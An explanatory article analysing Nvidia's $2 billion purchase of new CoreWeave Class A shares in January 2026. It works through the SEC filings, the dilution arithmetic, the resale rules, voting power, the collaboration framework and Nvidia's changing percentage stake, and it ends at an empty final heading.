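# Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in January 2026: the terms, the stake and the market's response

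## The two companies, the shares and the filings

On 23 January 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips for artificial intelligence, bought 22,935,780 newly issued shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing power on those chips. Nvidia paid $87.20 a share in cash, for a total of $2 billion. These terms come from CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a report to the US securities regulator. The two companies announced the purchase on Monday 26 January and said what they intend to build together.

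### What Nvidia sells and what CoreWeave does with it

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most of the work of training and running an AI model consists of such calculations. CoreWeave, founded in 2017, buys GPUs in bulk, installs them in data centres and charges customers to use them. It is known in the industry as a "neocloud", a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since March 2025. In its filings for that listing, the company reported having 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres (Fortune, 2025).

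Data-centre companies usually describe their size by electrical power. On 30 September 2025 CoreWeave had about 590 megawatts in use and contracts for about 2.9 gigawatts, according to its November results (CoreWeave, 2025). CoreWeave and Nvidia now speak of building more than 5 gigawatts of "AI factories", their name for such data centres, by 2030 (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave's customers are mostly AI developers and large technology companies. Meta signed a deal worth up to about $14.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's commitments reached up to about $22.4 billion.

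Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) calls CoreWeave a "key customer" of Nvidia. Nvidia held CoreWeave shares before January 2026, and the two companies have other commercial contracts with each other.

### Why CoreWeave needs outside money

CoreWeave has to pay for chips, buildings and power before a customer can use them, and it collects the rent over years. At the end of September 2025, its revenue backlog, the amount it expected to earn under contracts customers had already signed, was $55.6 billion. It can collect that money only if it builds the capacity and delivers the service.

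According to its cash accounts, CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.50 billion in the first nine months of 2025, while it spent $6.25 billion on property and equipment, excluding about $890 million of purchases under financing arrangements with equipment makers. It had to find the remaining $4.75 billion elsewhere. CoreWeave borrowed $7.56 billion, repaid $2.98 billion of older debt and raised $1.42 billion from its stock market listing.

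In November 2025 CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, forecast capital spending of $12 billion to $14 billion for the year, down from an earlier $20 billion to $23 billion. He expected the 2026 figure to be "well in excess of double" the 2025 figure, Fortune (2025) reported. Even from the bottom of his range, this means more than $24 billion.

### CoreWeave's finances before the deal

As of 23 January, CoreWeave's latest published results were for the third quarter of 2025, which it released on 10 November.

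| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365 million | $584 million | $3,559 million |
| Operating income | $52 million | $117 million | $44 million |
| Net interest expense | $311 million | $104 million | $841 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $360 million | $715 million |

In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's revenue was more than double that of a year earlier, and its loss was more than two thirds smaller. The loss shrank even though operating income fell by more than half, because the 2024 quarter had included a $341 million charge for changes in the value of certain financial instruments, which did not recur, and a $127 million tax benefit reduced the 2025 loss. Interest was about 23% of revenue and about six times operating income.

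On 30 September 2025, CoreWeave had about $14.0 billion of debt, excluding lease obligations, up from $7.9 billion at the end of 2024. Of the $14.0 billion, $3.71 billion was due within a year and $10.32 billion later. The company held $1.89 billion of unrestricted cash, about half the amount due within a year.

The borrowing was also expensive. In the third quarter CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of notes at 9% interest and arranged a $2.6 billion loan facility at four percentage points above a benchmark rate. Money from selling shares carries no interest and no repayment date. It also strengthens the balance sheet that lenders look at by adding to shareholders' equity, the accounting value of what the company owns minus what it owes. CoreWeave's equity was $3.88 billion at the end of September, so Nvidia's $2 billion equalled just over half of it.

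CoreWeave published its fourth-quarter figures, including active power of more than 850 megawatts, on 26 February 2026. They describe the company on the day of the sale more closely than earlier figures do, but they cannot explain the market's reaction in January because investors did not have them yet.

### Class A and Class B shares

Nvidia bought CoreWeave's Class A common stock, which trades on Nasdaq under the symbol CRWV and carries one vote per share. CoreWeave's founders hold most of its Class B shares, which carry more votes each. On 31 January 2026, eight days after the sale, 419,028,081 Class A and 106,660,052 Class B shares were outstanding, according to CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). The company's rules also provide for Class C shares, but none were outstanding.

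Class B made up 20.3% of all shares (106,660,052 ÷ 525,688,133) but carries a much larger share of the votes. Fortune reported that the three co-founders, Michael Intrator, Brannin McBee and Brian Venturo, together held 83% of the votes before the 2025 listing because of their special class of stock. The listing and later share sales will have changed that figure.

A "stake" in CoreWeave can mean a percentage of the Class A shares, of all shares or of the votes, and news reports do not always specify which. If a holder has only Class A shares, its percentage of Class A is the highest of the three figures and its percentage of the votes is the lowest.

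### Buying new shares and buying existing ones

An invented company makes the difference plain. It has 1,000 shares, which trade at $10 each, and an investor wants to put in $1,000.

If the investor buys 100 shares on the exchange, the $1,000 goes to the shareholders who sell them, and the company gets nothing. There are still 1,000 shares, and the investor owns 10% of them.

If the company instead creates 100 shares and sells them to the investor, the $1,000 goes to the company. There are now 1,100 shares, and the investor owns 9.1% of them (100 ÷ 1,100). A founder with 200 shares still has 200, but her stake has fallen from 20% to 18.2%, which is called dilution.

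Dilution alone does not make her poorer. The company was worth $10,000 and now has $1,000 more in cash, and $11,000 divided by 1,100 shares is still $10. She loses only if the company sells too cheaply. At $8 a share it would take in $800, and $10,800 divided by 1,100 comes to about $9.82, so each old share would have given up 18 cents to the newcomer. (The sum assumes that the company merely keeps the cash; what it does with the money may matter far more.)

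CoreWeave issued 22,935,780 new Class A shares and sold them directly to Nvidia, so it received the full $2 billion. If Nvidia had bought existing shares on Nasdaq instead, CoreWeave would have received no money for data centres.

### The three filings and their dates

Most of the hard facts about the deal come from Form 8-K, Schedule 13G and Form 13F, three forms that US law requires. All go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, which publishes them online. Each gives information as of one date, which may be weeks before publication. For example, Nvidia's first Schedule 13G on CoreWeave, listed on the data site PortfolioSavvy, reached the SEC 45 days after the date it covers.

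| Filing | Date it describes | Date of signature, receipt or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's first Schedule 13G on CoreWeave | 31 March 2025 | received 15 May 2025 |
| Form 13F for the fourth quarter of 2025 | 31 December 2025 | due 17 February 2026 |
| CoreWeave's Form 8-K on the sale | 23 January 2026 | signed 26 January 2026 |
| Nvidia's amended Schedule 13G | 23 January 2026 | signed 26 January 2026 |
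| Form 13F for the first quarter of 2026 | 31 March 2026 | due 15 May 2026 |

A company files a **Form 8-K** about itself when something important happens, in most cases within four business days, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*. Item 3.02 of the form covers private sales of more than 1% of the outstanding shares of a class. It gives the number of shares and the price, so investors can work out how much capital the company raised and how much dilution to expect. CoreWeave's report covers the shares it sold to Nvidia but not those Nvidia already had, so it doesn't show Nvidia's total holding. Companies can also use the form to publish plans. CoreWeave attached the joint announcement to its report, with a warning that the two companies might never complete the further agreements on which their plans depend. Those plans are therefore less certain than the completed sale in the same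 document.

A shareholder files a **Schedule 13G** to publicly report beneficial ownership of more than 5% of a class of listed shares, which broadly means having the power to vote or sell them. Investors who want control must use Schedule 13D instead, while those who do not may use the shorter 13G, as set out in the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. In its *Schedule 13G/A* (2026), where the "A" stands for amendment, Nvidia reported 47.2 million Class A shares and certified that it did not hold them in order to change or influence the control of CoreWeave. The form has lines for the number of shares and the percentage of the class, but none for the price paid or for separating new purchases from old ones.

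The rules on updating a Schedule 13G leave gaps for anyone following the holding over time. *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives a passive investor such as Nvidia two business days to report that it has passed 10% of a class of shares, and the same after any later rise or fall of more than 5% of the class. Other material changes can wait until 45 days after the end of the quarter, so the public might not learn of a modest sale in early April until mid-August. The investor need not file at all if its percentage moves only because the company's total number of shares has changed. When CoreWeave issues shares to other people, the percentage on Nvidia's last schedule therefore becomes too high, and Nvidia has no duty to correct it.

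**Form 13F** is a quarterly list of holdings that the SEC requires from investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities. It is due within 45 days of the quarter's end. "Managers" includes corporations that invest on their own account, so the rule can apply to a chip maker. For each holding, the form gives the number of shares and their market value at the end of the quarter. Because the value moves with the share price, an increase doesn't by itself show that the manager bought shares, and the number of shares is the better figure to compare between quarters.

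A manager's Form 13F does not include the prices it paid or any position it bought and sold within the quarter. According to the SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers must also leave out short positions, which are bets on a falling price, and must not subtract them from the shares they own. Managers generally do not report stakes in unlisted companies either.

Nvidia's Form 13F for December 2025 was due on 17 February 2026, more than three weeks after Nvidia bought its new CoreWeave shares, but it covers holdings on 31 December. A reader who checked the latest filing at the end of February would therefore have found a CoreWeave holding that excluded the January purchase. The first Form 13F that could include those shares was the one for 31 March, due in the middle of May.

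## Reading the terms of the purchase

CoreWeave's Form 8-K of 26 January 2026 gives the terms of the share sale in three sentences. The rest of the filing covers the announcement and the two companies' plans. The SEC sets the form's numbered headings, which are called items.

| Item | SEC heading | What CoreWeave put there |
|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | Unregistered Sales of Equity Securities | The contract, the number of shares, the price and the legal exemption |
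| 7.01 | Regulation FD Disclosure | A reference to the joint press release |
| 8.01 | Other Events | The collaboration framework and the goal of more than 5 gigawatts |
| 9.01 | Financial Statements and Exhibits | The list of attachments |

### What Nvidia bought on 23 January

CoreWeave and Nvidia signed a securities purchase agreement on Friday 23 January and completed the sale the same day, so Nvidia already owned the shares when the companies announced the deal on Monday 26 January. In many large share deals, the buyer pays weeks after signing, once regulators or shareholders have approved the deal.

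The number of shares and the price multiply out to the stated total:

22,935,780 × $87.20 = $2,000,000,016

The total exceeds $2 billion by $16 because CoreWeave sold whole shares, and one share fewer would have left it $71.20 short. The two sides therefore probably agreed on the round sum and the price first, then calculated the number of shares. The 8-K contains no explanation of how they arrived at $87.20 per share.

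It does contain a second dollar figure per share, the "par value" of $0.000005, at which Nvidia's whole purchase would have cost $114.68. Par value is a nominal amount that a company assigns to its shares for legal purposes, and it is unrelated to what they are worth.

Because Nvidia paid in cash, it did not hand over chips, or credit towards chips, in exchange for the shares.

### When Nvidia may resell the shares

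US law normally requires a company to register shares with the SEC before selling them and to give buyers a prospectus, a detailed account of the business and its risks. CoreWeave relied on an exception in Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 for sales by a company that involve no public offering. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the US Supreme Court held that this exception depends on whether the buyers can "fend for themselves" without the protection of registration. Nvidia easily meets this test because it was already a supplier, customer and shareholder of CoreWeave.

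The exception covers CoreWeave's sale to Nvidia but no later sale by Nvidia. Shares that a company sells in this way are "restricted", which means that the holder needs either a registration or another exemption before selling them to the public. The usual exemption is the SEC's Rule 144, which sets a holding period. For a company that regularly files reports with the SEC, as CoreWeave does, the period is six months from the date on which the buyer acquired and fully paid for the shares. The rule produces these dates for Nvidia's January shares, provided that Nvidia is not an "affiliate" of CoreWeave:

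| Period | Resale to the public under Rule 144 |
|---|---|
| 23 January to 22 July 2026 | Not available |
| 23 July 2026 to 22 January 2027 | Any quantity, if CoreWeave is up to date with its SEC reports |
| From 23 January 2027 | Any quantity, without that condition |

An affiliate is a person or company that controls the issuer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Affiliates face extra limits on selling, however long they have held their shares. In any three months, an affiliate may sell no more than 1% of the class or the average weekly trading volume of the previous four weeks, whichever is larger. One percent of CoreWeave's Class A shares was about 4.2 million shares at the end of January.

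Whether Nvidia is an affiliate depends on control, for which the law sets no fixed percentage. Nvidia has certified that it does not hold the shares to influence control of CoreWeave, and the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each. The size of Nvidia's holding, however, suggests that it could be an affiliate. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026) estimates on its cover the value of shares held by outsiders. It excludes holders of 10% or more of the common stock because they "may be deemed to be affiliates", but says this is not conclusive. After the purchase, Nvidia held 11.5% of the Class A shares but less than 10% of all the common stock. On these facts it is probably not an affiliate, in which case Rule 144 has allowed it to sell the January shares since late July 2026.

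Registration can be quicker. CoreWeave would file a statement with the SEC covering Nvidia's resale, and once that took effect Nvidia could sell to the public without waiting out the six months. A shareholder can insist on this only if it has a contract granting "registration rights". A demand right lets the holder require the company to file, while a piggyback right lets it add its shares to a filing that the company is making anyway. (Nvidia could also sell privately to another large investor, who would normally then hold restricted shares in turn.)

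### The terms that CoreWeave has not described

An investor who puts $2 billion into a company may well negotiate terms besides the price. Other shareholders would want to know whether Nvidia must hold the shares for a certain period, whether it gained a say in running CoreWeave, and whether the terms allow or forbid it to buy more.

The answers to these questions would be in the securities purchase agreement, but CoreWeave did not attach it to the 8-K. It attached only the press release and a data file for the cover page. CoreWeave's later filings describe the sale in no more detail. The notes to the accounts in its annual report, filed on 2 March, have one sentence on the purchase, giving the total and the price per share. CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders in April before their annual meeting, also has one sentence on the sale itself, repeating the date, the number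 of shares, the price and the payment in cash.

| Term | What it would do | What the 8-K and the proxy statement contain |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-up | Bar Nvidia by contract from selling for a set time | No mention |
| Registration rights | Let Nvidia call for, or join, a registered resale | None attached to this sale; older rights from 2024 |
| Board seat | Let Nvidia choose a CoreWeave director | No such right; no director from Nvidia in April 2026 |
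| Limit on further purchases | Keep Nvidia below an agreed stake | No mention |
| Right to buy more | Let Nvidia buy further shares on agreed terms | No mention |

Item 3.02 does not require a company to describe a lock-up or a limit on further purchases, so the filing's failure to mention them proves little about either. But if CoreWeave had sold Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, the same item would have required it to disclose their terms. The filing mentions none, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the January sale consisted of ordinary shares alone.

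In the proxy statement, CoreWeave also describes the special rights of other large shareholders, but it lists none comparable for Nvidia. Magnetar, an investment firm that lent to CoreWeave in its early years, has a right to buy at least 5% of the shares in any future public offering. It could also nominate a director under a May 2024 letter, which ended in November 2025. Nvidia was once party to a shareholder agreement on how to vote in board elections, but that agreement ended when CoreWeave listed its shares in 2025.

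CoreWeave disclosed no registration rights for Nvidia, which suggests that the January contract granted none. On 15 April 2026, CoreWeave sold 9,174,311 new Class A shares to the trading firm Jane Street at $109 each, for about $1 billion, using the same exemption as in the January sale. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the Jane Street sale is worded almost identically to the January report, but adds that CoreWeave gave Jane Street "certain limited piggyback registration rights". The proxy statement mentions those rights too. Since CoreWeave reported even these limited rights twice, it would probably have disclosed any it gave Nvidia.

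Nvidia may not have needed new registration rights. Under an investors' rights agreement of 16 May 2024, Nvidia and certain other shareholders can demand that CoreWeave register their shares or include them in a registration already under way. Whether this covers shares bought in 2026 depends on the agreement's definition of "registrable securities", which CoreWeave does not reproduce in the proxy statement. The rights expire four years after the company's stock market listing, or sooner for a holder that can sell all its registrable shares within three months under Rule 144 without limits on volume or method. If Nvidia is not an affiliate, the January shares met that condition in July 2026, and Nvidia can now sell them without CoreWeave registering them.

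The best place to start looking for the contract itself is the list of exhibits in CoreWeave's quarterly report for January to March 2026. SEC rules call for a company to attach a material contract outside its ordinary business to the report for the period in which it signed. The annual report's note on related-party transactions does not mention Nvidia. CoreWeave applies a narrower test there than in the proxy statement, which covers transactions with anyone holding more than 5% of a class of its shares. For example, the annual report stopped treating Magnetar as a related party once the firm had given up its board seat, held less than 10% of the votes and could no longer exercise significant influence.

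### The collaboration framework

The joint press release of 26 January distinguishes a completed transaction from a set of plans. Nvidia "has invested" $2 billion, while the companies "intend to" do everything else. *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice from CoreWeave's legal adviser Davis Polk, makes the same distinction between a share issue and a "related" framework under which the parties "intend" to work together. Neither the notice nor the 8-K mentions any term that would reverse the sale if the plans were not carried out.

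According to CoreWeave and Nvidia, the framework has four aims:

1. CoreWeave will develop and operate AI factories that use Nvidia's computing platform.
2. The companies will use Nvidia's "financial strength" to speed up CoreWeave's procurement of land, power and "shell", the data-centre building before the computers go in.
3. They will test CoreWeave's software and system designs and work towards including them in Nvidia's reference architectures, the standard designs that Nvidia offers to other cloud companies and to businesses. The software includes SUNK, which schedules large computing jobs, and Mission Control, which manages and monitors the machines.
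4. CoreWeave will be an early user of several generations of Nvidia hardware, including the Rubin platform, Vera processors and BlueField storage systems.

CoreWeave was already building on Nvidia's platform. All the GPUs in its data centres were Nvidia's, as it told shareholders in April. The hardware plan also covers parts for which CoreWeave has used other suppliers. Its annual report mentions central processors from AMD and Intel. The software plan could open a new line of business by putting CoreWeave's programs into data centres it does not run.

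The promise of Nvidia's financial strength is the vaguest of the four and could turn out to be the largest. It might mean loans, guarantees to landlords or something else, and the companies haven't published its form or amount. For comparison, Nvidia made a firm commitment in a deal with a different customer in August 2026, when it signed a guarantee for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will use. That guarantee is capped at $105 billion and covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). The published account of the CoreWeave framework includes no cap and no description of what Nvidia would have to pay for, or when.

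CoreWeave's goal of more than 5 gigawatts by 2030 is in addition to its contracted capacity, as the company clarified with its fourth-quarter results in February, according to the business news site Verdict. The press release had left this unclear, because "the buildout of more than 5 gigawatts" could also have meant CoreWeave's total size in 2030. CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the two together come to more than 8 gigawatts. Only about 850 megawatts were in use at that time. CoreWeave is responsible for meeting the target, because it develops and operates the sites under the framework. Nvidia has not promised in the published terms to buy or rent any of that capacity.

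### How firm the plans are

CoreWeave warns that these plans depend on the terms of the framework, on certain unnamed conditions and on "future execution of additional agreements and/or order forms". Any further agreements may have different terms from those the companies now expect. The two companies usually do business through order forms. Since April 2023, Nvidia has used them to buy cloud services from CoreWeave under a general services contract. Much of the framework could therefore take effect through a series of ordinary orders, without a single large contract for the public to read.

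The way CoreWeave reported the framework also suggests a loose arrangement. CoreWeave listed the framework under "Other Events" rather than Item 1.01, the heading for material agreements, and gave a date for the securities purchase agreement but not for the framework. Most of the detail appears only in the press release, which CoreWeave "furnished" to the SEC rather than "filed". The release therefore falls outside Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents, though the general rules against securities fraud still apply. Confirming that the framework is non-binding would require its text.

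CoreWeave's April proxy statement, issued three months after the announcement, gives shareholders an account of the company's dealings with Nvidia. The account covers the 2023 services contract, the supply of GPUs and the January share sale, but does not mention the framework or any contract putting it into effect.

The clearest progress since then has been on hardware. The Energy Mag reported that CoreWeave, announcing its results for the second quarter of 2026, said it was the first in the industry to start up and validate Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system from the new generation named in the framework. This is the early adoption the companies described in January, but it does not commit Nvidia to help pay for land, power or buildings.

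## Working out Nvidia's holding before and after

Nvidia owned 24,277,573 CoreWeave Class A shares before the purchase. It bought another 22,935,780 on 23 January, bringing its holding to 47,213,353. The 47.2 million shares cited in many news reports are this new total, which includes the purchase.

### Why 47.2 million is the later figure

On its amended Schedule 13G, Nvidia gave the day of the sale, 23 January, as the date of the event it was reporting. In its April proxy statement, CoreWeave cites the schedule as a report of ownership "as of January 23, 2026". Subtracting the new shares gives the earlier holding:

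47,213,353 − 22,935,780 = 24,277,573

The date alone doesn't quite settle the matter, because Nvidia could in principle have reported what it held that morning, before the sale. Its Forms 13F do settle it. 13Foresight, a website that compiles these quarterly lists, has the following figures for Nvidia's CoreWeave shares:

| Date of holding | Shares | Change in the quarter | Date filed |
|---|---|---|---|
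| 31 March 2025 | 24,182,460 | First report | 15 May 2025 |
| 30 June 2025 | 24,277,573 | +95,113 | 14 August 2025 |
| 30 September 2025 | 24,277,573 | None | 14 November 2025 |
| 31 December 2025 | 24,277,573 | None | 17 February 2026 |
| 31 March 2026 | 47,213,353 | +22,935,780 | 15 May 2026 |

The subtraction gives exactly the December figure. Two of the three numbers come from Nvidia and one from CoreWeave, so a mistake by either company would probably have caused a mismatch.

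If Nvidia had already held 47,213,353 shares before the purchase, it would have held 70,149,133 afterwards. Its Form 13F for 31 March would then have listed about that many, unless it had sold exactly as many shares as it had just bought. Nvidia listed 47,213,353, and the same number for 30 June and 30 September 2026.

The purchase increased Nvidia's holding by 94.5% (22,935,780 ÷ 24,277,573), so "nearly doubled" is accurate, but "doubled" is slightly too strong. Doubling the holding would have taken another 1,341,793 shares, which would have cost about $117 million at the same price.

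### How Nvidia acquired the first 24.3 million

Nvidia first invested in CoreWeave in 2023, when CoreWeave was still private. The technology site Techdatorom (2026) puts the sum at $100 million. Parameter, a financial news site, dates the first investment to 2021. CoreWeave's services contract with Nvidia dates from April 2023, which is more consistent with a 2023 investment but doesn't prove it.

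CoreWeave listed its shares in March 2025, and press reports at the time put Nvidia's order in the flotation at about $250 million. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, the company sold 37 million shares in the flotation at $40 each. At that price, $250 million would buy 6.25 million shares, about a sixth of those sold. Investors do not always receive their full order, but if Nvidia did, an estimated 17,932,460 of the shares it held at the end of March 2025 came from before the flotation.

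Nvidia's *Schedule 13G* (2025) gives the first official count of its holding. On 31 March 2025, three days after trading in the shares began, Nvidia held 24,182,460 shares, or 7.0% of Class A. PortfolioSavvy lists 345,463,714 shares outstanding beside this filing, which is 24,182,460 divided by 0.07. The site apparently worked backwards from the rounded percentage, so its number can't be used to check that percentage. Any count between about 343.0 million and 347.9 million would also have rounded to 7.0%.

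Nvidia then gained 95,113 shares between April and June 2025. They added only 0.4% to the holding and would have cost $3.8 million at the flotation price. Neither a Form 13F nor a Schedule 13G requires a holder to give the reason for such a change, and the source of these shares remains unclear. Two events in that quarter could account for them:

- In April 2025 the banks running the flotation bought an additional 2 million shares from CoreWeave at $40, and some of these could have gone to Nvidia.
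- CoreWeave also acquired another business that quarter. If it paid partly in shares, and Nvidia owned part of that business, Nvidia would have received CoreWeave shares in exchange.

An exchange would explain the odd number better than an order, since investors tend to order round amounts. This is a guess, but the shares are too few to affect the percentages below.

Nvidia's quarter-end holding of CoreWeave shares did not change during the second half of 2025. Its percentage of Class A shares still fell, from 7.0% in March 2025 to about 6.3% in January 2026, because the number of Class A shares rose.

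### From 6.3% to 11.5% of Class A

Nvidia reported that it held 11.5% of the Class A shares after the purchase. It did not give the total that it used for this calculation, but the total follows from the other two numbers:

47,213,353 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 410.6 million Class A shares after the sale

410.6 million − 22.9 million ≈ 387.6 million before the sale

24,277,573 ÷ 387.6 million ≈ 6.3%

Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported the same 6.3% on the day of the announcement, using figures from the data company LSEG. Jander's *NVIDIA Tops CoreWeave Stake with $2 Billion* correctly gives the holding as "about 6.3%" before the purchase and 11.5% after.

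Nvidia's holding rose by 94.5%, from 24.3 million to 47.2 million shares, but its percentage stake rose by only about 84% because of dilution. The total number of Class A shares grew by 5.9%, from 387.6 million to 410.6 million. If Nvidia had bought the same number of existing shares on the stock exchange, the total would have stayed at 387.6 million and its stake would have reached 12.2%. The larger total also reduced every other Class A holder's percentage by about 5.6%.

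The 11.5% is probably a little high, though the difference is unimportant for most purposes. CoreWeave had 394 million Class A shares on 31 December 2025, over 6 million more than Nvidia's percentage implies for the total before the purchase. Adding the new shares gives about 417 million, of which Nvidia held 11.3%, up from 6.2%. Nvidia probably used an older share count, because SEC rules let a shareholder rely on the company's latest quarterly or annual report, which in late January was the one CoreWeave had published in November.

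### Nvidia's part of the whole company and of the votes

All of these percentages leave out the Class B shares, with their ten votes each. CoreWeave's share counts for 31 January give three different results:

| Measure | Calculation | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 47,213,353 ÷ 419,028,081 | 11.3% |
| All shares | 47,213,353 ÷ 525,688,133 | 9.0% |
| Votes | 47,213,353 ÷ 1,485,628,601 | 3.2% |

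The total number of votes is the number of Class A shares plus ten times the number of Class B shares (419,028,081 + 10 × 106,660,052).

The middle row very probably explains the reports of a 9% stake. Techdatorom, for example, wrote that the purchase had raised Nvidia's ownership to "approximately 9%". Techdatorom is not a careful source, since its article is dated Friday 16 January, a week before the sale, but describes an announcement made on a Monday. Still, its percentage agrees with CoreWeave's share counts, so it need not contradict the 11.5% in Nvidia's filing.

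The opposite mistake is more common. Vena (2026), in *Nvidia Just Doubled Down on Its Largest AI Holding*, wrote that Nvidia "now owns 11.5% of the company", but that is its percentage of Class A shares. The better measure of how much of CoreWeave's business belongs to Nvidia is 9%, because the two share classes have different voting rights but equal claims on the company's profits and assets.

Even the 9% figure excludes shares that CoreWeave has promised but not yet issued. At the end of 2025, its employees and directors held options and stock awards covering 59.8 million shares. If CoreWeave had issued all those shares at the time of the sale, Nvidia would have held about 8.1% of the company.

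### How the percentages have changed since January

Nvidia held the same number of CoreWeave shares from the purchase to 30 September 2026, but CoreWeave has issued more shares, including those it sold to Jane Street in April. The table starts with the last count before Nvidia's purchase.

| Date | Class A shares | Class B shares | Nvidia's part of Class A | Of all shares | Of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
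| 31 December 2025 | 394 million | 108 million | 6.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 31 January 2026 | 419.0 million | 106.7 million | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| 15 April 2026 | 443.0 million | 100.0 million | 10.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| 30 April 2026 | 447.6 million | 98.0 million | 10.5% | 8.7% | 3.3% |

CoreWeave's proxy statement reports that Nvidia held 10.66% of Class A shares and 3.27% of the votes on 15 April. The other percentages are calculated by dividing Nvidia's holding by the share counts in CoreWeave's annual report, proxy statement and quarterly report.

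After January, Nvidia's percentage of CoreWeave's shares fell, but its percentage of the votes rose slightly because some Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, became Class A shares, which carry one. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of Class A shares rose by 34 million and the number of Class B shares fell by 4 million, so about 4 million shares must have moved from Class B to Class A. Between the end of January and the end of April, the total number of votes fell by about 58 million even though the number of shares rose by almost 20 million, so Nvidia's 47.2 million votes became a slightly larger percentage of the total.

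In its second-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) reported an average of 551 million shares of all classes between April and June. Measured against that average, Nvidia held about 8.6% of the company, though this figure is rougher than the earlier one.

In August, Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) put Nvidia's stake at "close to 13%", much higher than any of these counts supports. For 47.2 million shares to be 13% of Class A, the class could contain only about 363 million shares, and CoreWeave had passed that number before the end of 2025. To hold 13% at the April count, Nvidia would have needed about 58 million shares, 11 million more than it reported for either June or September.

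### What the holding allows Nvidia to do

Nvidia reported sole power to vote and sell all 47,213,353 shares. It reported no shared power over any shares and did not tick the box for members of a group, so by its own account it has no agreement with other shareholders to vote together.

It can do little with the votes on its own. CoreWeave's proxy statement shows how they stood on 15 April, the date that determined who could vote at the annual meeting on 8 June:

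| Holder | Part of Class A | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Intrator, chief executive | 1.19% | 38.70% |
| Brian Venturo, chief strategy officer | Under 1% | 20.30% |
| Brannin McBee, chief development officer | Under 1% | 14.59% |
| Magnetar | 17.07% | 5.34% |
| Nvidia | 10.66% | 3.27% |
| Jane Street | 6.53% | 2.00% |

Intrator and Venturo together had 59% of the votes, counting options they could exercise within 60 days, and would still have had a majority without the options. All Class A shares together had less than 31%, so Nvidia would have lost a vote against the founders' Class B shares even if every Class A shareholder had sided with it.

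Sophia reported that the purchase moved Nvidia from third to second among CoreWeave's largest shareholders. That is right for Class A shares, of which only Magnetar held more in April. Intrator was also ahead of Nvidia, with 61.5 million shares, when both share classes and the options are counted. Nvidia ranked fifth by number of votes.

Jander argues that the arrangement puts CoreWeave "in NVIDIA's power". Nvidia cannot direct the company with about 3% of the votes, so any such power would come from CoreWeave's reliance on Nvidia's chips and financial support.

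### Why Nvidia changed the rule it files under

Nvidia filed its two schedules on CoreWeave under different parts of the same SEC rule. In May 2025 it ticked Rule 13d-1(d), which early investors typically use after a company lists because they already own more than 5% without having made a purchase that requires disclosure. They do not have to declare their intentions, and Nvidia entered "Not Applicable" in the space for a certification.

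An investor can lose access to that route by buying more than 2% of the class within 12 months, and the January purchase was about 5.6% of the enlarged class. Nvidia therefore had to file either the longer Schedule 13D or a Schedule 13G under Rule 13d-1(c), which is open to passive investors with less than 20% of a class. It chose the Schedule 13G, which is why it certified in 2026, but not in 2025, that it was not seeking control.

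Nvidia could later give up its passive purpose, but it would then have to file a Schedule 13D within five business days, and could not vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing. The certificate also allows Nvidia to vote in the ordinary way and to keep trading with CoreWeave as a supplier and customer. It covers only the purpose of the shareholding, not how much commercial influence Nvidia has.

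### Whether Nvidia became an insider

Section 16 of the US Securities Exchange Act treats a shareholder with more than 10% of a class of listed shares as an insider, along with the company's directors and senior officers. The 10% test applies to Nvidia's share of Class A, so owning 9% of the whole company does not exempt Nvidia.

Such a shareholder has to report its holding on a Form 3 within ten days and its later trades on a Form 4, usually within two business days. It must also give the company any "short-swing" profit, which is profit from buying and selling the shares within six months. The company can claim that profit without showing that the shareholder used inside information.

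Nvidia appears to have come under these rules on 23 January, which would have made its Form 3 due by 2 February. Banks, fund managers and some other financial institutions can leave out shares they hold for clients without seeking control. An ordinary company that files under Rule 13d-1(c) has no such exemption, and Nvidia listed itself on the schedule as "CO", the code for a corporation.

It is unclear whether Nvidia filed a Form 3. CoreWeave's proxy statement cites a Schedule 13G and Forms 3 and 4 for Magnetar's figures, but only the amended Schedule 13G for Nvidia's. This is weak evidence that Nvidia had not filed a Form 3, because CoreWeave may have seen no need to cite a second form that gave the same figure. Readers can check the SEC's online database, which lists these forms under the names of both the company and the shareholder.

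The short-swing rule probably does not apply to the January purchase. In *Foremost-McKesson v. Provident Securities* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the purchase that takes a shareholder over 10% does not count towards such a profit. Only later purchases count, and Nvidia's quarterly reports show no increase since then. The reporting duty matters more in practice. While Nvidia is above 10%, the public should learn of a sale within days, whereas a Form 13F might not reveal it for months.

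Nvidia may have dropped below 10% without selling any shares. That would happen once CoreWeave had more than 472.1 million Class A shares, about 24.6 million more than at the end of April. In the three months to the end of April, the number of Class A shares rose by about 19 million, excluding those sold to Jane Street. At that pace, it would have passed 472.1 million around the end of August 2026.

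### Old figures reported as new ones

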